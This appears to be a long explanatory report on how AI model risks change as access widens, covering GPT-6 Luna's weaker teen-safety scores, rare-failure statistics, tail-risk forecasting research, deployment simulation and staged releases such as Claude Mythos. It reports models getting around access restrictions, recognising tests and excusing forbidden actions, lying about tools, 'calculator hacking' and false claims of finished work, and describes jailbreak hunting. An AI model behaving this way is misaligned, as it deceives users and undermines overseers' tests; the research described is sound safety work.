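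Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later. The European Commission followed on 26 January, investigating among other things whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's new features before releasing them.

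### GPT-6 Luna and users under 18

In the most recent case, the warning came from OpenAI's own tests. ChatGPT runs on several models, and free users get one of the cheaper ones. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI began replacing the free users' model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with GPT-6 Luna, as part of the wider release reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026). A day earlier, the company had published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The card showed that the new model had scored lower than the old one on several tests of how it treats users under 18.

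OpenAI had introduced these tests only two months before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August models, explains that they use some of the hardest examples from real conversations, including attempts to trick the model. A score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's rules for teenagers, so 1.000 would be perfect. For sexual content, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) recorded 0.904 for GPT-6 Luna, against 0.984 for the model it replaced. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the score for emotional reliance, which concerns whether the model encourages teenagers to become dependent on it, along with results from the general tests:

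| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Answers that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, users under 18 | 0.984 | 0.904 | From 1.6% to 9.6% |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | 0.927 | 0.734 | From 7.3% to 26.6% |
| Sexual content, general | 0.971 | 0.899 | From 2.9% to 10.1% |
| Gore, general | 0.867 | 0.812 | From 13.3% to 18.8% |
| Self-harm, general | 0.932 | 0.901 | From 6.8% to 9.9% |

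A fall from 0.984 to 0.904 means that the model broke the rules six times as often. On the under-18 test for sexual content, GPT-6 Luna did slightly better than the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT had used earlier in the year and which scored 0.888. On the under-18 test for emotional reliance, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, well below the five models in the August card, which had all scored at least 0.921. These comparisons with older models are approximate because OpenAI sometimes changes its tests and grading.

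According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI said that the new model was more willing to answer factual questions about sensitive subjects. Its human reviewers found that most of the answers that broke the rules were not severe. It had also added classifiers, separate programs that detect and block unsuitable content, to protect minors. The tests use deliberately difficult examples and leave out some of the finished product's safeguards, so their results do not show how often an ordinary user would receive an answer that breaks the rules.

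This explanation is plausible for sexual content. A model that answers more of a teenager's questions about sex will sometimes give more detail than the rules allow, and a refusal can also do harm if the teenager needed the information. The explanation is less convincing for emotional reliance. According to the August card, OpenAI trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and a greater willingness to answer factual questions does not obviously explain why a model would start presenting itself that way. A classifier is probably less helpful for emotional reliance too. It can recognise a sexually explicit paragraph, but dependence can develop over weeks of friendly messages that each look harmless.

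The protections for teenagers also depend on an assumption about access, that ChatGPT correctly identifies which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August, says that ChatGPT places users in its teen mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult gets the adult rules, and GPT-6 Luna's scores had fallen on some of the general tests too.

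The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, independently tested the safeguards around the model by sending ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of teen mode. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to take part in explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parents' accounts received no alerts. Fried reported in *Not safe for kids* (2026) that the group had called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

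The institute published its findings the day before GPT-6 Luna reached free users, so they almost certainly describe ChatGPT with the older models. The findings do not show that the new model harmed anybody, but they weaken the argument that other safeguards will make up for a less careful model. However, the classifiers against sexual content may work better than the parental alerts did.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's position. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users, scored lower than its predecessor on self-harm in long simulated conversations (0.901 against 0.967). OpenAI then tried it with real users, saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the results differed. A lower score on hard examples may therefore make no visible difference in ordinary use, or it may make a difference that a trial is too small or too short to detect.

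### Who was new to GPT-6 Luna?

Most of the children who got GPT-6 Luna had already been using GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed the model behind the same chat window. The release still widened access, because the same users could now reach a different model. But it did not invalidate any earlier judgement about who would use ChatGPT. OpenAI knew that teenagers would use the new model and tested it for them.

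The model had already reached other people in September, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced it with prices for developers who wanted to build it into their own products. Those weeks of use were weak evidence about the free version, because a fault in how a model talks to lonely teenagers would rarely show up among customers who use it to write code or summarise contracts. OpenAI also updated the model again before the October release, which further weakened the evidence.

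Testing only GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger model from the same generation, would also have led to the wrong conclusion about Luna, the model that free users receive. The company trained both with similar methods. OpenAI reported that Astra kept to its limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna, however, did worse than its predecessor on several of the same kinds of test.

In October, ChatGPT began to include clickable diagrams, calculators and small games in its answers. Nothing links this change to the lower scores, which come from tests of the model's replies. The number of conversations matters more. Free users have had unlimited text chats since August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose that teenagers have ten million conversations a day and that one in 10,000 is as difficult as the test examples on sexual content. If nothing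 else intervened, the old model would break the rules in 16 of those 1,000 difficult conversations and the new one in 96. Teenagers would receive 80 more answers a day that OpenAI's own rules forbid, though both totals are tiny shares of ten million.

Unlike xAI, which ignored the warning, OpenAI measured the decline, published it, gave reasons for accepting it and added a safeguard. The decision is still open to criticism. The free users' old model scored better on these tests, and OpenAI could have kept it for teenagers until it had repaired the new one. Keeping the old model would also have had drawbacks, because the new one made fewer factual errors by almost every measure, including on medical questions, and was harder to trick over several messages than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further update on GPT-6 Luna from 29 October, so the scores above describe the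 version free users received first.

### What does wide use reveal that a small test misses?

Scott had a point about how companies learn, though he was wrong that nobody could have found Bing Chat's hostility before its launch. A tester usually works through a list of things to try and stops at the end of the day. Roose talked to Bing Chat for two hours out of curiosity, and other users tried arguments and games that no list would have included. After ten days of wide use, Microsoft had many examples of failures and could see that they tended to come late in long conversations, a pattern that a single complaint on a support forum could not have shown.

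OpenAI's tests for teenagers exist partly because ChatGPT is widely used. The company builds them from difficult conversations people have had with ChatGPT, and builds one of its factual accuracy tests from answers users reported as wrong. If only a few hundred adult testers had used its earlier models, OpenAI would have had far fewer examples of what teenagers ask and might not have noticed that GPT-6 Luna handled them worse.

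Real use also avoids a growing problem with laboratory tests, which is that models can recognise them. In an OpenAI test of whether models get around restrictions on what they may access, GPT-6 Luna did so in 15.9% of cases, less often than its predecessor, according to 华尔街见闻. But OpenAI noticed that its models increasingly recognised when they were being tested and sometimes justified a forbidden action by pointing out that the environment was artificial. A model that reasons this way may behave better with real users than in the test. Another model might behave well only because it has recognised the test, in which case its developer would discover the fault after release.

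The argument for learning from wide use is strongest when the developer has already looked for the faults it could expect and can undo the harm quickly. Microsoft could shorten Bing Chat's conversations in an afternoon, and most of the people the chatbot had insulted were adults who found the experience strange or funny. When X changed its rules, a woman whose altered photograph had already spread across the site could not get it back. xAI also learned very little from her case, because journalists had described the same abuse seven months earlier.

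## How much can a small trial tell about a wide release?

Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI all had some warning of the problems described above. Suppose instead that a trial finds nothing wrong: testers send a new model 1,000 queries, and it never gives a harmful answer. This rules out frequent failures but not rare ones. A model that fails three times per 1,000 queries on average still has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 queries without a failure:

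(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A larger trial lowers this limit in proportion, but a popular model answers so many queries that even a low limit allows many failures:

| Queries tested without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
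| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |

These limits apply only if the graders notice every failure and the test queries are a random sample of what the model will receive. If the graders miss half of the failures, each limit doubles. The limits in the table are also too low if ten testers each try 100 versions of the same idea, because their queries are not independent.

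A failure that happens once per million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a 1,000-query trial, but a billion queries should produce about 1,000 of them. Deployed models process billions of queries daily, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), so a billion queries could be less than a day's use. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that, under heavy use, two models with similar benchmark scores may differ by an order of magnitude in their expected number of failures.

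Developers can often fix or plan for a kind of failure they have already seen, so they also want to know how likely the next session is to bring a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when to stop testing. In its method, an imaginary gambler bets against a claim, for example that new kinds of failure still turn up in at least 10% of sessions. The gambler gains money after each session that shows no new kind of failure and loses money after each session that does. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so the tester can reject the claim when that happens.

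In a test on nearly 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, since almost one session in ten could still bring a new kind of failure.

### What if the new users are different?

So far, only the number of queries has changed. But a wider release usually brings in different people as well. Suppose vetted testers cause a failure once per million queries. After the release, 0.1% of queries come from people who know how to provoke the failure and succeed once in 100 attempts, while everybody else behaves like the testers. The overall failure rate becomes:

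0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

This is about eleven times the rate in the trial. A billion queries would now produce about 11,000 failures, about 10,000 of them from the small group. Those 10,000 would probably also do more harm, because the people in this group were looking for dangerous answers, while someone who gets one by accident may well ignore it.

The result depends heavily on the size of the group. If the group sends 0.01% of the queries, the overall rate only doubles, but if it sends 1%, the rate rises about a hundredfold.

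A larger trial with the same testers would measure the one-in-a-million rate more precisely but would not reveal the problem. If the developer instead hires testers as skilled as the hostile group, a trial of only 300 queries has about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. That trial would measure only how often these testers succeed. To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer also needs to know what share of public queries such people will send.

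Statisticians can correct for a difference between testers and users if they know how large it is. Li and colleagues do this by giving more weight to failures on queries that will be more common after release. If skilled attackers send 0.01% of the test queries and 0.1% of the public ones, each failure they cause counts ten times. The method requires a known upper limit on these weights, and it cannot work if the trial included no skilled attackers, because there are no failures of theirs to weight. A developer opening a product to a new group will rarely know the right weights in advance.

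Even a system perfectly corrected for a new mix of queries can leave many of them unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. About 6% of the queries in its evaluation data fell outside what the system covers. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, the old rule for when to answer was right only 75.3% of the time. Adjusting the rule for the exact new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all queries.

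People also change what they ask in response to the product. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that queries depend on the interface, the model's earlier answers and the work people are doing. A developer can describe future queries mathematically, but users' actual queries may not match that description. A new interface feature, such as Grok's edit button, can therefore change the queries even if the users stay the same.

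### Forecasting from near misses

A trial without failures may still contain near misses. Language models' output is partly random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a specified unwanted behaviour in a given model. Two queries that were each refused ten times may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 100 and one in a billion.

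Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast failures that a trial is too small to show. They distinguish several kinds of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries the model receives, which roughly measures the best attack anyone will find. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each gets a single answer:

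1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of one in 100,000, the aggregate risk is about 63%. The paper also forecasts how many queries will exceed a chosen probability, which shows how common reliable attacks will be.

Their forecasts rely on the way the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. They first convert each probability p into a score, which makes differences between very small probabilities easier to compare:

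ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, they estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher. Among 1,000 test queries, for instance, about 1% should score above the tenth highest. They fit a straight line to these ten points:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that one query in n reaches, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

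Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast worst-query risk, e^(−e^(−Q(n))). This is called the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three standard shapes statisticians use to describe the extremes of random samples.

Suppose a test shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and one query in 1,000 has at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

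| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 340 |

A trial of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures here. But according to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that produces a failure for anyone who repeats it a few hundred times.

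To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may then release a model that is not ready.

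The remaining forecasts could be very wrong, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of the large misses involved probabilities so small that the absolute error hardly mattered. A developer could therefore use the forecast as a warning, but would be unwise to treat it as a precise rate.

The main experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly. But a model can phrase the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained accurate and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

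The researchers also tested the method on a model's own choices. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for 100,000 different assistants, and asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about matters such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The prompts were ordinary instructions, not attacks, so the method may also help with failures that nobody is trying to cause. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it would do.

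Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to widening access. The first is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so the same kinds of query are equally common in both. The experiments guaranteed this because a single model wrote all the queries for a given substance and the researchers divided them at random. A company that tests a model on its staff and then releases it to the public has no such guarantee. Data from a beta test would help, as Jones and colleagues note, but only if the beta testers resemble the eventual users.

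The second assumption is that attackers do not adapt. In the experiments, the query-writing model got no feedback on which of its attempts had nearly worked. Real attackers can read a refusal, change their wording and try again, or copy a method someone else has published. Once they do this, the worst of their million queries may be much worse than the worst in a random sample of a million.

The forecasts also covered at most about a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend smoothly that far but have not tested it because writing and checking that many queries would cost too much.

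### Estimating answers that almost never appear

A forecast like this needs good estimates of elicitation probabilities, including very small ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a single answer can hide. They sent 313 plainly harmful queries to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. They first took one answer per query, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each query:

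| Model | Queries with a harmful answer on one attempt | Queries with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 would look nearly equal in a trial that asked each question once. With 10,000 attempts, Llama gave a harmful answer to almost three times as many questions as Phi-4. The questions contained no tricks, so an attacker with no skill could have obtained these answers by repeating the question.

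Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal signals to make a less cautious copy, which gives harmful answers often enough to count, and corrected for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as only a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the estimates from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

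They also found that harmless rewording can enormously change the probability of a harmful answer. Another model rewrote each question in 25 ways without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% for a rewrite that asked how such beliefs could "be most potently spread". New users who are no cleverer or more hostile than the testers may therefore get different results just by phrasing things differently, as teenagers or people writing in a second language probably would.

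Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their rewritten queries to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But they divided the queries at random, so most questions probably had rewrites in both parts. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than predicting the risk from what a new group of people will ask.

Their method requires the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that does not need them. It repeatedly adjusts queries towards those that produce more extreme behaviour, while tracking how rare those queries are. They used it to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long answers. But they generated the queries from an artificial distribution,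 and changing that distribution substantially changed the estimates. They therefore warn against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Other researchers have been reducing the computation this calculation needs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid needing an altered copy of the model by devoting more computation to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too small for ordinary sampling to be practical. It also warns that a change in the queries, such as the arrival of deliberate attacks, can make these failures much more common, and better estimates of rare answers do not remove that problem.

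### Forecasts that came out too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Gumbel-tail method on real people's queries. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users shared in return for free access. From the English queries marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, for eleven models ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

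For each of the eleven models, the forecast was too low for at least some numbers of queries. At the number of queries where a model's forecast was least accurate, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. In the Gemma 3 family, the forecast was too low by a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next smallest, and 246 for the largest.

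A change of users cannot explain these errors, because Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries and the later ones from the same collection. One of their explanations is that a small sample can miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 1,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 44 queries will probably contain none, while a release with 10,000 queries will contain about ten. The line then fits only the ordinary queries and passes below the scores of the dangerous ones. Another possibility is that the highest scores do not follow a straight line.

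This is a warning about small tests more than a refutation of Jones and colleagues. The forecasts for the eleven models used only 44 test queries each, compared with 100 to 1,000 in the original experiments, and concerned a single word at the start of an answer. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat queries to forecast results on 50,000 others, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five measures they tried, one of which also concerned offensive words. The direction of the error evidently depends on the measure and the size of the test, so a developer cannot correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

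They also tested a deliberate change in the queries, using a "password game" in which a model had to keep a password secret from queries meant to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest family of queries and the later set contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a forecast worsens when the test users are gentler than the later ones, though it comes from an artificial game with a small model.

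No standard check of similarity can rule this problem out. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. In their example, about two queries in the whole deployment are much more dangerous than the rest, whether the deployment has a million queries or a billion. A company could compare its testers' queries with the public's, find hardly any difference, and still miss the most dangerous ones.

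Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model, since a better formula will not help if ordinary queries reveal little about rare ones. They train the model to make its worst failures predictable from its near misses. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic queries, their first attempts damaged the models so badly that most replies to ordinary questions consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left the models usable and reduced the error about threefold. The idea is promising, but a company using it would have to avoid merely teaching the model to do well on the measure.

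### Replaying real conversations

Developers with an existing product can also get realistic queries from what people asked the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. It takes a past ChatGPT conversation, removes identifying details and cuts the conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies as its forecast for the release. After the release, it grades the new model's real conversations in the same way and compares the results.

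OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four successive releases between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, it classified 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, but it recognised almost all of the conventional tests.

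The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. A problem's rate changed by at least half in only 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse difficult queries from the past, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses were ties, because those tests found no extremist content in any of the models. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the scores were closer, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

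Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, they compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, which is that each problem would remain exactly as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 problems but was no better overall. It did have an advantage where rates changed substantially, winning in 8 of 11 cases. The following examples include some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

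| Misbehaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search for information, was about 21 times as common as the simulation predicted. Assuming no change would have given an estimate off by a factor of about three. The simulation also predicted that emotional reliance would fall slightly, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. GPT-6 Luna later scored much worse than its predecessor on the same kind of problem in OpenAI's tests for teenagers.

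Most errors were smaller. OpenAI reports that its forecasts across the releases were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if a problem occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, the forecast might be about 7 or 15. But the team finished improving the simulation after GPT-5.4 was public, so the final forecasts could not have informed that release. The team did commit to those forecasts before looking at the results, which prevented it from adjusting them to match. The original forecasts, made before the release, did not beat the usual tests by a statistically significant margin.

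The simulation also cannot find very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a popular model sends a billion messages, a problem just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times. The company and the researchers therefore recommend continuing deliberate attacks and other targeted tests.

Williams and colleagues also investigated where the errors came from. They first had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations and compared the results with its real replies. Any difference had to come from flaws in the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently. They then had it replay GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the change in conversations mattered. The largest errors came mainly from flaws in the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of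 about 2.5.

### Would the forecast hold for a new population?

Williams and colleagues measured the effect of changes in what users ask across successive versions of one product with much the same users, so their result does not mean that developers can mostly ignore such changes. The conversations used for the GPT-5.4 forecast ended about six weeks before the period used to check it. Those conversations excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who build on OpenAI's models, users of its coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own employees, and users who did not let the company learn from their conversations.

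The worst-case error of 2.5 times therefore applies to an update of a chatbot for people who already used it. In the earlier example, a hostile group that sent only 0.1% of queries raised the failure rate elevenfold. OpenAI's results don't rule out a change of that size, because no such group arrived between versions. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results do not cover large changes in what a model can do.

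Even with the same product, the rates were not very stable. For a typical problem, they varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the model's instructions during those periods, so users may not have caused the variation. But the variation still makes it harder to be sure that the conversations hardly mattered.

A more basic obstacle when access widens is that the new group's conversations do not exist yet. Microsoft could not have replayed the public's arguments with Bing Chat before the public had them. The method suits a release such as GPT-6 Luna's much better than a company's first release to teenagers, because the same teenagers had already been talking to Luna's predecessor.

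*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) comes closest to a test on different users. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use. The conversations were two to three years old and came from users who had agreed to make them public and were therefore probably less likely to discuss private matters. The forecasts from WildChat were still within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. This is surprisingly accurate and suggests that many ordinary failures don't depend closely on who is asking.

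But both groups were people chatting with OpenAI's models, so this was a smaller change than moving from employees to the public. The forecasts were also much less accurate where use had changed most. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short conversations, and few of its users asked a model to act for them.

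Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested an agent on about 120,000 tasks that the company's employees had given to Codex, using another model to imitate the tools so that the agent could not damage real systems. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, a model trying to tell the simulation from the genuine version did no better than chance. This helps OpenAI predict how a new agent will behave when its employees use it. But people outside the company may give the agent tasks that no employee would think of, or leave instructions for it on a web page, and even a perfect replay of the employees' work would include neither.

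## Does releasing a model in stages reduce the risk?

Employees' tasks cannot show what strangers will ask of a model, so a developer may let strangers in gradually and watch what happens. In *staged deployment*, the developer releases a model to successively larger groups and decides before each enlargement whether to go ahead. These are the usual groups:

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can do if something goes wrong |
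|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees of the company that built it | Retrain it or switch it off without affecting customers |
| Vetted partners | Organisations that the developer has approved | End one partner's access |
| Paying customers | Anyone with an account who pays | Close accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model |
| General public | Anyone, often free of charge | The same, with far more accounts to watch |
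| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers | Nothing about copies that people already have |

Few models pass through every stage. Paying customers and the public often get a model on the same day, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their best models. A developer can also offer one model in two versions, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for approved organisations.

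### An early example: GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release widely known with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually convincing text for its time, and OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news and spam. The company had trained the model in four sizes and at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It published the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

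Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's texts. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, which suggested that releasing the largest would add little danger. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI published the largest version anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

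OpenAI published the weights of a larger version of GPT-2 at each stage, so it could delay the next version but not withdraw those already released. In the 2026 releases, developers have mostly kept the weights private and varied who may use the model. GPT-2 is also poor evidence that staged release reduces risk. Little harm followed the full release, but that could be because the delay helped or because the model was never very dangerous.

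### Mythos: from 50 organisations to the public

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that it did not plan to release this model generally, but hoped to offer equally capable ones once it had better safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the restriction. Access then changed quickly:

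| Date in 2026 | Whose access changed | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, many in power, water, healthcare and communications | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The general public | Fable 5, with strict safeguards |
| 9 June | Existing partners | Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards |
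| 12 June | Everyone | Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The general public | Fable 5 again, with an additional safeguard |
| 21 August | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Results of security scans by Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify | One of three levels of access to several models |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. This was good evidence that the model could do useful security work, but little evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, because the partners used the model without them. They needed the abilities that Fable 5 would have to withhold from the public.

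The evidence for the public release came mostly from people trying to break the new safeguards. The most important safeguards were classifiers, which detected requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Testers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past safeguards, and especially for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic reported at the launch that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours on this in a bug bounty, which pays people to report faults, and had found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test.

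Anthropic had also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before using them on a model like Mythos. This approach stages releases by model instead of by user. Its advantage is that ordinary customers, including dishonest ones, test the safeguards while a failure would still do limited harm.

The timing of the release is hard to explain. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew, so had every other developer. Seven days later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. The last test results may have arrived that week, or the first statement may already have been out of date when it appeared. Outsiders had little time to check the decision. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the whole change of position had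 taken less than three months.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the organisations using Mythos 5 for defence. Although the company could grant access group by group, it had no way to withdraw access from only the group that the government named.

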